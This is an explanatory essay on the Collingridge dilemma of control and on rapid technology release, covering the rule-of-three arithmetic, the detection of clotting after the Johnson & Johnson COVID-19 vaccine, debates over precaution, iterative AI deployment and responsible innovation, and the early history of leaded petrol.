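# Moving fast with technology: what rapid release with little testing has led to, and how the harm was found

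## The dilemma of control, and what a test before release can miss

Rapid release means putting a new technology into public use after little testing, then learning about its faults as people use it. Critics say that products released this way do harm nobody planned for, and that by the time anyone notices, the product is too widely used to change easily. Defenders answer that people learn things from use that they cannot learn from any trial, and that delaying a useful product also harms people. Much of the scholarly argument goes back to *The Social Control of Technology*, a 1980 book by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy at the University of Aston.

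Collingridge wanted to know how a society could keep its technologies from doing harm. He began with two conditions, that somebody must know a technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and that somebody must be able to change it to avoid them. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time. While a technology is young, people can still change it, but "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify the effort. Once the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Collingridge called this the dilemma of control, and many later writers call it the Collingridge dilemma. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, found that work on responsible innovation, which asks innovators to anticipate harm and respond to it, often cites the dilemma but engages little with the argument around it.

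His example was the car. In 1908 designers and lawmakers could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they had no way to foresee air pollution, the effects of lead in petrol or dependence on a fuel that runs out. Decades later these problems were well known but very hard to fix, because so much else had come to depend on the car. Collingridge called this entrenchment, meaning that changing one technology requires changing many others.

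In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) noted that Collingridge never set out the dilemma of control formally, and did so himself. Either people try to control a technology by predicting its effects, and fail because the predictions are unreliable, or they react to effects as they appear, and fail because the technology has grown rigid. Croy rejected this version as too strong, since it implies that control always fails, while prediction comes in degrees. His example is the electric car. In 1990 nobody could predict everything that would follow from adopting it, but forecasters could tell far more about its consequences than anyone in 1908 could have told about the petrol car's.

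### Missing knowledge and missing control

A law-review article, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, splits the dilemma into two parts, knowledge and control, and checks them against several decades of environmental and safety regulation. Knowledge means knowing what the risks are, which activities cause them and how. Control means having the technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support to act on them. The article finds that the two vary separately, so the dilemma is severe in some cases and barely arises in others.

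When a new engine emits gases that chemists already understand, for instance, regulators can foresee much of the harm. They still tend to act late, though not from ignorance. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began cleaning them up. With nuclear power, knowledge is poor because serious accidents are rare and have tangled causes, but control is strong because there are few plants, competent organisations run them, and almost nobody in politics opposes strict safety rules as such. Both knowledge and control were poor for chlorofluorocarbons, the gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Nobody knew that chlorine from them destroys the ozone layer until the chemists Molina and Rowland worked it out in the 1970s, and by then the gases were in use on a large scale, with an industry ready to defend them.

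### The argument about speed

None of this is yet an argument about speed. Collingridge's dilemma would trap a slow and careful developer too. The car took decades to spread, and the slowness did not tell anyone in 1908 what was coming. The critics of rapid release make a narrower claim, namely that short testing and fast release cause harm that a slower release would have avoided. It runs roughly like this:

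1. Tests before release miss some harms, and small or short tests miss more of them.
2. A fast release puts the product in front of a great many people while those harms are still unknown.
3. Discovery comes late, because harm takes time to appear and then somebody has to notice it and trace it to the product.
4. By that time people, firms and other products have adapted to the newcomer, so correction is slow and expensive.

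All four statements can be true of a product without the conclusion following. The conclusion depends on a comparison with a slower release that never happened, and it holds only if that release would have gone better, counting whatever people would have lost by waiting.

How much a slower release reduces exposure also depends on how the harm is discovered. If a harm strikes within days and investigators need about six cases to see a pattern, releasing the product at half the pace means those cases take about twice as long to accumulate, but six people are still harmed. The slower release spares only those who would have been harmed while the cases were being reported. If the harm takes five years to show, everyone who takes up the product in those five years does so before the first case, and halving the pace halves their number. The case for going slowly is therefore much stronger for delayed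 harms than for quick ones, and stronger still where the product becomes entrenched early.

### Why a test misses a harm

A test can miss a harm that is rare, that appears after the test ends, that appears only once many people use the product or change their habits around it, or that nobody measured.

A test can miss a harm that takes longer to appear than the test lasts. When the US Food and Drug Administration reviewed the COVID-19 vaccine made by Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson company, in February 2021, the people in the vaccine's main trial had a median follow-up of 58 days, according to the agency's *Janssen Ad26.COV2.S (COVID-19) Vaccine VRBPAC Briefing Document*. The trial could not have shown a side effect that took a year to develop, however many people took part.

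Some harms appear only when a product is used at scale, so testing a single one cannot reveal them. In the 1950s, Haagen-Smit traced Los Angeles's smog to the combined exhaust of the city's cars, which a manufacturer could not have discovered by test-driving one car. Tests can also miss how people react to a product. *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of fuel economy. A test on a track would show the full saving from a car that uses less petrol per mile, but cheaper driving leads people to drive more, which can undo up to a third of that saving. Such effects are hardest to foresee for products with many possible uses. The article's example is the smartphone, which has affected road safety and the social lives of adolescents.

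Testers choose what to measure based on the mechanisms of harm they already know about, so they also miss harms that work by a new mechanism, even when the substance is familiar. In the 1960s Rachel Carson drew attention to the ecological damage from certain chemicals that build up in animal fat. Thirty years later Colborn and her colleagues found that some of the same chemicals also disrupt hormones, at much lower concentrations. This was news even though the chemicals had already received intense scrutiny. According to the law-review article, a newly identified mechanism of harm is likely to be a better predictor of difficulty and delay than a new technology.

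### The rule of three

Rarity is the one reason that yields to simple arithmetic. Suppose each user of a product runs the same independent risk $p$ of some harm, and a trial gives the product to $n$ people. The chance that none of them comes to harm is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest risk that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance at 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small risks $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so

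$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Under the rule of three, if $n$ people try something and none comes to harm, the 95% upper bound on the risk is about $3/n$. The true risk may be far lower, or zero. For a harm with risk $p$, a trial needs about $3/p$ people to have a 95% chance of including at least one case.

In the Johnson & Johnson trial, 21,895 people received the vaccine. For any harm that did not occur among them, the bound on the risk is 3/21,895, which is about 1 in 7,300, or 137 per million. A harm with a smaller risk than that could easily have produced no cases in the trial. The FDA warned in the same document that use in large numbers of people might reveal rarer or more serious effects than the trial had.

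The FDA authorised the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 27 February 2021. On 13 April, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended pausing its use, in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021). Six vaccinated women aged 18 to 48 had developed clots in the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. Doctors now call this condition thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS). Americans had by then received more than 6.8 million doses, so the first count came to about 0.9 cases per million doses, roughly 150 times lower than the lowest rate the trial could have ruled out.

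The count then rose to 17 cases by late April, according to Shay, Gee and colleagues (2021) in *Safety Monitoring of the Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) COVID-19 Vaccine*. Farizo, Nair and Marks (2022) give two later totals in *CBER recommendation to revise the Emergency Use Authorization*.

| Source and period | Cases | Doses | Cases per million doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuchat and Marks, to 12 April 2021 | 6 | 6.8 million | 0.9 |
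| Shay and colleagues, to late April 2021 | 17 | 7.98 million | 2.1 |
| Farizo and colleagues, to 31 August 2021 | 54 | 14.1 million | 3.8 |
| Farizo and colleagues, to 18 March 2022 | 60 | about 18.6 million (worked back from the rate) | 3.2 |

Nine of the 60 patients died. Part of the early rise came from a change in definition, because the first count included only clots in the brain and later counts added clots elsewhere. Symptoms also took one to two weeks to appear, and some of the first 6.8 million people had been injected too recently to show them. A first estimate of a rare harm is likely to be too low for reasons like these.

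### The one case the trial did see

The trial did record one such clot. A 25-year-old man with no medical history had a seizure on day 19 after his injection, and doctors found a bleed in his brain and then a clot in one of its large veins. The company paused the trial. The investigators first thought the vaccine was responsible, but after consulting experts they settled on "not related" and pointed to a preceding infection and an anatomical anomaly as possible contributors. The FDA would not rule out the vaccine as a cause. It also noted a small imbalance in clots of all kinds, with 15 events in the vaccine group and 10 in the placebo group, and recommended surveillance.

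So the rule of three, which assumes no cases, does not strictly apply to this harm. With one case among $n$ people, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of about $4.7/n$, here 1 in 4,600. At the rate of 3.8 per million, the expected number of cases in the trial was 0.08, so there was about an 8% chance of seeing any at all. The investigators got an improbable early warning, but it is hard to blame them for not recognizing it, because one clot in one young man looks just like bad luck.

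A trial would have needed roughly 780,000 vaccinated people, about 36 times as many as this one had, to have a 95% chance of producing even one case, and one case would have left the same puzzle. A South African study of 477,234 health workers suggests how little a very large study can settle. *Vascular thrombosis after single dose Ad26.COV2.S vaccine in healthcare workers* records one clot in the brain's veins, in a woman in her thirties whose platelet count was normal. For women of her age, that was 2.8 times the expected number, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 15.4.

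Post-release monitoring, the organised collection of evidence while a product is in use, found the harm. The United States had two such systems. One, v-safe, sent text-message surveys to people who signed up, and about 339,000 recipients of this vaccine answered at least one. That was enough people to detect sore arms and fevers, but too few to detect a harm that affects four people in a million. The reports of clots came through the other, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System, which accepts reports from doctors, manufacturers and the public. Its weakness is that it depends on people to report, but the vaccine's authorisation required health workers to report serious events, and the system covered every dose in the country. A few days before the American pause, doctors in Europe had also described similar clots after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a related design. According to a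 timeline by Nair, an FDA official, vaccination began on 2 March and the six cases occurred between 19 March and 12 April. The detection lag, counted from first use to the pause, was six weeks.

The agencies could stop new injections at once, and they lifted the pause after ten days with a warning attached. But they waited until May 2022 to restrict the vaccine to people who could not or would not take another. Farizo and colleagues also report that the share of cases ending in death did not fall after the pause, although doctors by then knew what to look for and which usual treatment to avoid.

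On these figures, a slower release would probably not have been better. The trial was large and the clots appeared within weeks, so watching the same volunteers for another year would have revealed little more about the clots. Waiting would also have meant more hospital admissions for COVID-19. In a later FDA count, 2 people in the vaccine group and 29 in the placebo group were admitted with the disease from two weeks after the injection onwards, in groups of nearly 20,000. That is over a thousand admissions avoided per million people in about two months, against about four cases of TTS. The volunteers lived where the virus was spreading fast, so the benefit would be smaller in places where it was spreading more slowly, or where people could get a different vaccine without this risk. When the FDA restricted the vaccine in 2022, it based the decision on the danger of TTS and also took into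 account that such alternatives were available.

### What longer testing can catch

Longer testing catches delayed harms if the test outlasts the delay, but nobody is going to run a test long enough to catch a harm that takes decades to appear.

For rare harms, the length of a trial matters much less than its size. Following 20,000 people for twice as long doesn't help detect a reaction that only occurs in the first fortnight. Doubling the number of people halves the upper limit on how common a harm could be if the trial finds no cases, but the cost rises quickly. Eventually the public is the only group large enough to reveal the harm, and the practical choice is how closely to monitor people after release.

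Tests of any length mostly miss harms that come from widespread use or from people adapting to a product, because the tests don't include the conditions that cause them. Staged release, in which a small share of users gets the product first, can show how those users change their behaviour, but not what happens when everyone has done so. For harms nobody measured, more time helps only if somebody discovers the mechanism in the meantime, or if the harm becomes obvious without measurement. Measuring more things would help more, though testers can hardly list what no one has thought of.

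"They should have tested it for longer" is therefore a good objection to some releases and an empty one to others. For any particular product it depends on the answers to five questions:

- What did anyone test before release, on how many people and for how long?
- What did the tests miss, and was it rare, delayed, dependent on wide use, or simply unmeasured?
- Who found the harm: the maker, a regulator, or somebody outside both?
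- How late did they find it, counting from release or from the first known injury, and how many people had the product reached by then?
- Could anyone still correct it, and at what cost?

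## Five answers to the dilemma

People can try to escape the dilemma of control by learning more about a technology while it is still easy to change, or by keeping it easy to change until they know more. Collingridge wanted technologies to stay changeable. Practitioners of technology assessment and responsible innovation try to learn early, and supporters of precaution want to delay wide release until there is evidence. Other writers think release is the best way to learn, though they disagree about how much supervision the learning needs.

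### Choosing technologies that are easy to correct

Collingridge adopted the philosopher Karl Popper's view that mistakes are unavoidable and that nobody can fully justify a decision in advance. In standard decision theory, a planner lists the possible outcomes, gives each a probability and chooses the option with the highest expected gain. Collingridge thought this was hopeless for a new technology, because planners cannot foresee the outcomes. He called their situation ignorance, as opposed to risk. He advised them to ask which technology would have the least serious consequences if they turned out to be wrong about it, rather than which would turn out best.

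He called this property corrigibility. On the definition that Croy quotes, a decision is corrigible if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does only small damage, which they can also put right quickly and cheaply. Genus and Stirling list several routes to it that Collingridge treated as equivalent. These three matter most here:

- Keep options open. If engineers develop several technologies for the same job, nobody has to rely on one of them.
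- Keep control cost low. Control cost is what it takes to apply a remedy to a mistaken decision. Where planners can't estimate it, they should prefer the option with low fixed costs, because they lose less if they have to abandon it.
- Choose systems that are insensitive to error. In such a system planners find and fix a mistake so soon that they end up nearly as well off as if they had chosen correctly at the start.

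This is why Collingridge disliked large units with long lead times. He found that nuclear power, big irrigation schemes, system-built tower blocks and the American space shuttle all took a long time to build, came in large units, needed heavy capital spending and depended on specialised infrastructure. Their size may make them cheap to run, but it also makes mistakes slow and expensive to correct.

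A made-up example shows the trade-off. Planners forecast that a region will need 1,000 megawatts of new generating capacity in ten years. A single large station takes ten years to build, so they must order all of it today. Small units take two years, so the planners can wait eight years and order whatever they then think necessary, but each megawatt costs 20% more. Count the cost of one megawatt from the large station as 1. If the forecast is right, the large station costs 1,000 and the small units cost 1,200. If the region turns out to need only 600 megawatts, the large station still costs 1,000, but the small units cost 720. Let $p$ be the probability that the forecast is wrong in this way. Small units are cheaper on average when

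$$1200(1-p) + 720p < 1000,$$

which means when $p$ is above about 42%.

Planners may also never find out that they were wrong. Collingridge described a "hedging circle" in energy policy, in which planners forecast high demand to be safe and build enough supply to meet it. Consumers then use more energy because it is plentiful, and the growth in demand appears to confirm the forecast.

Croy's main objection is that nobody can say how much corrigibility is worth having without the kind of prediction that Collingridge ruled out. In the example above, the choice depends on $p$, and truly ignorant planners cannot assign a value to $p$. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring the air for exhaust fumes, let alone the harm from not monitoring it. Croy also points out that options are worth keeping open only if they are useful. Every decision closes some options and opens others,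 and judging which are useful again requires some foresight.

Collingridge's partial answer, which Croy quotes, is that planners can judge a system's flexibility from the system itself, without knowing how it will interact with the world. That seems right, since anyone can see from the start that a dam takes longer to build and is harder to remove than a pump. But planners learn only which option is more flexible, not whether the flexibility is worth what they give up for it. When a problem is urgent, such as the search for a treatment for AIDS, a less flexible course may be better. As a compromise, Croy proposes that some of the options under development should always be corrigible. This rule is weaker than Collingridge's but much easier to defend, because it requires only a rough idea of what might go wrong.

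This advice is not an argument for slowness in itself. A company that releases a program hastily but can replace it overnight if it is faulty may be in a better position than an irrigation authority that has planned carefully for twenty years.

### Studying the effects in advance

Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's likely social effects, done early enough to inform decisions about it. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental law professor Edward Parson judges that neither technology assessment nor environmental impact assessment has often guided decisions in advance, as both were meant to. Assessors turned to narrower questions that they could answer, or the assessment became little more than a required procedure.

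Responsible innovation is a more recent answer, and its supporters don't claim to predict what a technology will do. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out an influential version in 2013, with four parts. Anticipation means exploring what might happen, including unintended effects. Inclusion means involving the public and other affected groups early. Reflexivity means that scientists, funders and regulators examine their own purposes and assumptions. Responsiveness is the "capacity to change shape or direction" as values and circumstances change (quoted in Genus and Stirling). *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, an earlier work by Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, has nearly the same four parts under slightly different names. Responsiveness resembles Collingridge's corrigibility, but it is a property of the organisation developing the technology rather than of the hardware.

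The approach has changed at least one decision. Owen worked with the British research councils to apply it to the country's first climate engineering project, which included a planned field trial. According to the University of Exeter, the project team decided against the trial and instead consulted the public and other interested groups more widely. Exeter was presenting the impact of its own professor's work. The case was also an easy one, because the project was still research and no company had a product to defend.

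Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation make little use of Collingridge's arguments, above all his concern with power and accountability. Officials in the European Union, for example, tend to treat innovation as good in general, so discussion turns to how to carry out a plan rather than which plan to choose. Organisers invite the public to take part, but powerful institutions have often made the important commitments elsewhere. Collingridge expected experts to disagree and to serve the organisations that paid them. He wanted rival groups to share power, each with a veto, and to keep criticising a technology for as long as people used it. Genus and Stirling concede that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how weak groups could make powerful ones listen. This is a large gap, which they say later writers on responsible innovation have not closed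 either.

Inclusion can fail even where nobody is trying to keep control. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, describes a software developer who knows that a temporary store keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it. The developer sees this as a technical trade-off, not a decision about privacy, and so never mentions it. If the developer does raise it, managers may discount the warning because they trust developers on code but not on ethics. A workshop can bring the right people together and still solve neither problem. Gogoll's argument is mostly theoretical, though it draws on earlier studies of AI companies. He still regards participation as necessary.

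Anticipation can also misdirect attention. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher van de Poel (2015) recalls the debate about "grey goo", an imagined swarm of tiny robots that copy themselves until they consume the planet. Eric Drexler, who introduced the idea, later agreed that it was unlikely and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention. Defenders of anticipation can fairly reply that this is a reason to anticipate better. But van de Poel's wider point still holds, because even good anticipation leaves surprises.

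### Asking for evidence of safety first

The precautionary principle is the rule that serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proved the harm. A stronger form requires developers to produce evidence of safety before they release a product widely.

The case for precaution is largely that the people who stand to gain from an innovation will push harder than those who stand to lose. This is because, as Parson observes, the benefits tend to be immediate and concrete, and to go to particular people, while the harms tend to be delayed, unexpected and spread over everyone. He cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries. When nobody knows how much fishing a stock can bear, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate, and the fleet takes too many fish. If developers have to supply the evidence, they no longer benefit from uncertainty.

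The standard example comes from medicine. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues, 2025) cites thalidomide, a drug that caused severe physical abnormalities in more than 10,000 babies. The United States responded by passing a law that required rigorous clinical trials for new drugs. The case suits the argument well because the injuries were visible at birth, and a study that followed pregnancies to term could have found them.

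For AI, Eguiluz and colleagues favour the regulatory sandboxes in the European Union's AI Act. A sandbox is a supervised setting in which a developer can train and test a system before selling it. Officials advise on the risks and can suspend the work if serious problems appear. A sandbox is a milder precaution than a ban and can produce evidence early, but it can't show what happens once millions of people rely on a system.

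The obvious objection is that nobody can prove a product safe. *Society as a laboratory* (Krohn and Weyer, 1994) quotes Ted Doan, a former president of the chemical company Dow, who said in 1983 that "you cannot prove that something isn't harmful". Doan had an interest in saying so, since Dow had made herbicides contaminated with dioxin, but the logic is sound. By the rule of three, even a very large trial with no injuries cannot exclude some remaining risk. A regulator can therefore ask only for a certain amount of evidence, and somebody has to decide how much. Supporters of precaution can answer that regulators should ask for more where the damage would be severe or permanent. That is sensible, but it works only for harms that somebody has thought of.

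Parson accepts that precaution means controlling some things too tightly, but he thinks this may still be necessary where the stakes are high and nobody understands the mechanism well. His example is gene-editing kits, which hobbyists could buy for about $200 when he was writing. A government that wants control has to act on the research or the sale, before thousands of people have such a kit at home, or else hope for the best. Officials would be acting on weak knowledge, so they would need to be able to tighten or loosen the rules as they learned more. He also wants them to take some speculative questions seriously, such as how people might want to use a new capability.

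He acknowledges that regulators would take power from elected bodies, and that companies would need some way to contest decisions based on thin evidence. Mistaken warnings are another drawback, and how serious it is depends on how often early warnings turn out to be false alarms, which researchers have tried to count.

### Releasing first and correcting later

Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that demanding safety in advance can make people less safe, because the same activity usually brings both benefits and dangers. Jogging, for example, raises the risk of a heart attack during the run but lowers it over the rest of the week, so forbidding it because of the danger during the run would do harm. In the same way, a society that allows no trial of a new product until it can rule out error gives up whatever safety the product would have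 brought.

Wildavsky also contrasted anticipation with resilience, the ability to cope with dangers that nobody expected. According to van de Poel's summary, efforts to anticipate and prevent risks often reduce resilience. Money that a government spends on guarding against one possible accident is not available if a different one happens.

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made a related case for digital technology in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argued that governments should allow new technologies by default unless there is a compelling case that they will do serious harm. In his view, people can deal with most problems as they arise, through the courts, competition, education and changing social norms. He also argued that if governments base policy on the worst imaginable cases, the best cases will never come about. The Trump administration took a similar line on AI in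 its 2025 AI Action Plan, which Eguiluz and colleagues quote as warning against "smothering" the technology in bureaucracy "at this early stage". Collingridge thought that a technology was easiest to control at an early stage.

AI developers have their own version, iterative deployment, in which they release a series of systems and learn from how people use each one. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, explained its reasons in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). It had once pictured human-level AI arriving in a single sudden event, and thought the best preparation was to treat existing systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to warrant. It took that approach with a language model called GPT-2, which it at first held back. By 2025 it expected a continuous series of more capable systems. In its view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current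 one, and gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

This argument depends on the next system behaving much like the last one, so that what developers learned from the last one is still useful. If the next system can do something quite new, the old lessons may give them false confidence. Supporters of iterative deployment would say that frequent releases keep each step small. Frequent releases may do this, but the size of a step depends on how much the system's abilities have changed, not on how many months have passed.

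A more general objection is that an error can be corrected easily only if somebody notices it while the product is still easy to change. Wildavsky and Collingridge both believed in trial and error, but Wildavsky relied on the general ability of a society to recover, while Collingridge wanted people to choose technologies whose errors would do little harm. Collingridge also worried about products that everyone comes to depend on. According to Genus and Stirling, he thought competition makes correction harder, because rivals concentrate on improving the same technology and stop looking at alternatives. Trial and error may also be unfair, since the people hurt by an early version may not be the ones who gain from the later, better one.

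The Johnson & Johnson vaccine supports the defenders of early release on the harm done by delay and the value of learning from use. It also shows that they need a reporting system to exist before release, because the clots were discovered through one the government already had.

### Treating release as an experiment

If the public is going to be the test population anyway, perhaps developers should treat release as an experiment and accept the duties that come with one. Krohn and Weyer developed this idea, first in German in *Gesellschaft als Labor* (1989). They begin with a bargain in which society lets scientists make mistakes freely, provided the mistakes stay in the laboratory. Scientists must be able to stop or reverse what they do there, or its effects must be too small to matter outside.

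Krohn and Weyer argue that some questions cannot be answered in the laboratory. The long-term effects of a chemical depend on what it does in soil, in food and in the body over many years. In 1948, when the insecticide DDT was just coming into wide use, the American Medical Association warned that its chronic effects were "entirely unexplored". Safety engineers build theories about accidents to prevent them, but they can fully test those theories only when accidents happen.

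On this view, a release counts as an experiment only if it has hypotheses, arrangements for observing the effects, and an organised research process. A company that sells a product and does not monitor its effects has exposed people to the risk without setting up any means of learning from it. Krohn and Weyer conclude that society will have to negotiate the terms of such experiments, but they do not propose any.

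Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of operating it. Google's computerised glasses were experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a known design is not. Nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects after more than fifty years of use, yet people have very little experience of storing its waste, which must be kept safe for up to 10,000 years.

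The usual rule for experiments on people is informed consent, and earlier writers had proposed it for technology too. Van de Poel thinks it fails here. Developers often cannot identify everyone whom a technology will affect. If they could, each person would have a veto over something that might benefit millions. And nobody can inform people of risks that nobody knows. He therefore goes back to four broader principles of medical ethics, compares them with three codes for research on human subjects, and derives sixteen conditions:

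- To avoid harm, developers should first use other reasonable ways of learning about the risks. They should then monitor the effects while respecting privacy, be able and willing to adapt or stop, contain the risks, scale up deliberately, keep the set-up flexible and leave society's resilience intact.
- To do good, they should have reason to expect social benefits, and it should be clear who is responsible for each task, from setting up the experiment to stopping it.
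- To respect people's autonomy, they should inform them, obtain approval from a democratically legitimate body, give people influence over the experiment and let them withdraw.
- To be just, they should keep vulnerable people out of the experiment, give them extra protection or make sure that they particularly benefit. They should also share dangers and benefits fairly, and reverse any harm or, failing that, compensate for it.

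Van de Poel's list combines several of the other answers, taking gradual scaling from Popper, flexibility from Collingridge and resilience from Wildavsky. He presents the conditions as duties that stronger moral reasons can override, not as a checklist. That is reasonable, but it means two people can apply all sixteen conditions to the same product and disagree about whether to release it.

Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, doubts that the comparison with experiments holds. In a laboratory, the experimenter stands outside the thing under study, sets the conditions and can end the experiment. Nobody stands outside an electricity network. The network includes laws, billing systems and workers who may go on strike, and many of the people inside it are trying to redesign parts of it for their own purposes. Stopping may not restore the earlier state, since people will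 have changed their lives in the meantime. And if developers keep changing the product, they no longer know which version each lesson came from.

Van de Poel can accept much of this. He expects learning by trial and error with no single experimenter, so he asks for a clear division of responsibility. Kroes's objection is also weaker for some products than for others. A company that runs an online service can give a new version to a random half of its users, compare them with the other half, and withdraw the new version the same day. This A/B test gives the company much of the control that Kroes finds missing from the electricity network. But the test gives users no say, and it can't undo a change in their habits. An online product can therefore satisfy the scientific side of van de Poel's framework fairly easily and still fail the democratic side.

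### Where control has been easy and where it has been hard

All five answers assume that the dilemma is a serious obstacle. Parson's review of past regulation suggests that it is less serious than Collingridge feared. He describes three types of risk that societies have handled fairly well and three that they have found harder.

| Type of risk | Knowledge of the harm | Ability to control it | Parson's examples |
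|---|---|---|---|
| Easier: new product, familiar mechanism of harm | Good | Late, but it catches up | Known pollutants from new engines or factories |
| Easier: precaution built into the system | Poor at first, better with experience | Strong | Nuclear power, civil aviation |
| Easier: risk that arises in research | Very poor | Very strong | Early genetic engineering, particle colliders |
| Harder: newly discovered mechanism | Disputed | Weak, because the product is already in wide use | Smog, acid rain, ozone loss |
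| Harder: harm that depends on social response | Poor until use spreads | Weak, because control has to reach users' behaviour | Smartphones, climate engineering |
| Harder: ill-defined technology | Poor, because one name covers many things | Weak, because rules miss their target | AI, nanotechnology, synthetic biology |

When the mechanisms are familiar, supporters of regulation often fail in their first attempt or two. As the product spreads, its makers find it harder to claim that the pollution is too small to matter. Meanwhile, engineers show that cleaner designs work at moderate cost. Parson adds that regulation that catches up later counts as a success only if the damage can still be reversed. A collapsed fish stock, for instance, may not recover once the rules are in place.

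Nuclear power is the most surprising entry, because Collingridge saw it as the clearest case of his dilemma. Parson cites about 35 deaths soon after the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and an estimate of about 4,000 eventual cancer deaths. He compares this with an estimate that pollution from American coal-fired power stations caused 13,200 deaths in 2010 alone. He attributes nuclear power's safety record partly to several layers of protection in equipment, procedures and training.

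He admits that a few decades without many deaths are weak evidence about rare disasters. By the rule of three, forty years without a serious accident at one plant would rule out only a yearly risk above about 7%, although experience from many plants narrows the range considerably. Collingridge also objected to nuclear power as a large and inflexible investment, not only as a dangerous one. The safety record doesn't address that objection, because a plant can run safely for decades and still have been an expensive mistake.

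Parson's research cases are harder to interpret. In the 1970s some biologists feared that modified organisms might escape and spread, and scientists halted the work while they assessed the danger. They later resumed under stricter laboratory rules, and no catastrophe followed. Physicists considered whether collisions in new particle accelerators could destroy the Earth. Control was easy in these cases because a few public bodies funded the work and a few laboratories did it. But the experts knew so little that their assessments may have been more ritual than measurement. Parson allows that humanity may simply have been lucky.

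Harm that depends on social response, one of the harder types, is a special problem for regulators because the same product may be useful or dangerous depending on who has it. A rule against the product punishes harmless users, while a rule about behaviour is difficult to enforce and may restrict people's freedom. When a technology is ill-defined, it is also unclear what the rule should cover. For example, Parson says researchers easily got around clumsy laws against cloning by changing their methods slightly. He expects more cases of both kinds as general-purpose technologies such as AI and gene editing spread.

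He offers these types as suggestions. They overlap and do not cover every case, and he found them by looking for what past successes had in common and what past failures had in common. Someone who chose different cases might see different patterns. The types are still useful for choosing among the five answers. Assessment before release is most likely to work where the mechanism is familiar, because assessors know what to measure. Where the mechanism is new or the harm depends on how people behave, assessors can't know this in advance, so monitoring the product in use and being able to change it matter more.

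Parson does not sort his cases by how quickly a product spread, though delay mattered in some of them. The accelerators took years to build, and physicists used that time to examine the danger without halting anything. They could do so because somebody had already said what the danger might be. Chlorofluorocarbons were used for decades without such a warning because nobody had thought to ask what happened to the gases in the upper atmosphere.

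## Leaded petrol, and how often early warnings were false alarms

Collingridge pointed out that nobody in 1908 could have foreseen the harm lead in petrol would do. By the time leaded petrol first went on sale in February 1923, several scientists had foreseen much of this harm and warned the manufacturer. The fuel still spread around the world and remained on sale somewhere until 2021. Critics of rapid release often cite the case because the launch was hasty and the removal took most of a century, but haste explains only part of what went wrong.

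### The launch and the refinery deaths

Early petrol engines suffered from knock, in which the fuel ignites too soon and wastes power. In December 1921, Thomas Midgley's laboratory at General Motors discovered that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead to each gallon prevented it. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that a dose cost about a penny and that Midgley hoped to earn $36 million a year from a fifth of the market. In 1923, Irénée du Pont, whose chemical company made the additive, told his technical director to treat the work "like a war order", because each day saved was a day's advantage over competitors. Leaded petrol went on sale fourteen months after the laboratory's discovery.

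In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. The Surgeon General then asked General Motors whether it had considered the danger, since small daily doses of lead build up in the body. Midgley replied that the company had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken". He was still confident that nobody would be able to detect lead in an average street. Herbert Needleman and Gee describe the exchange in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. Needleman did some of the research that ended the use of leaded petrol, so he was writing partly about his own opponents.

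The first people to die were seven workers who made the additive at plants in Ohio and New Jersey, between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924. Standard Oil, a partner with General Motors and DuPont in a joint venture called the Ethyl Corporation, then started up a more dangerous plant at Bayway, New Jersey. DuPont engineers who visited in September 1924 thought its precautions "grossly inadequate". In late October five men from the plant died within a week, after hallucinations and violent fits, and dozens more fell ill. Needleman and Gee count at least 11 deaths at the three companies' sites, and Kovarik counts 19. Moving fast was clearly harmful here, because the companies already knew that the compound killed workers and expanded production before making it safe.

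### The seven-month study

New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol. The companies replied that the diluted fuel was harmless to the public, and pointed to a new animal study by the US Bureau of Mines. General Motors had paid for the study on terms that let the Ethyl Corporation criticise and approve drafts before publication. Independent doctors objected that the bureau had used too few animals for too short a time. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning, added that the researchers had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up as it would in a street.

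The Surgeon General called a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public or the government noticed. Hamilton said that people could control conditions in a factory but not across a whole country. The delegates had expected to meet for several days and discuss other additives too, but the conference ended after one day. The Ethyl Corporation agreed to suspend sales while a committee of medical experts investigated.

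At this point both of Collingridge's conditions for control seemed to hold. Experts had described the danger, and the product was two years old and temporarily off the market.

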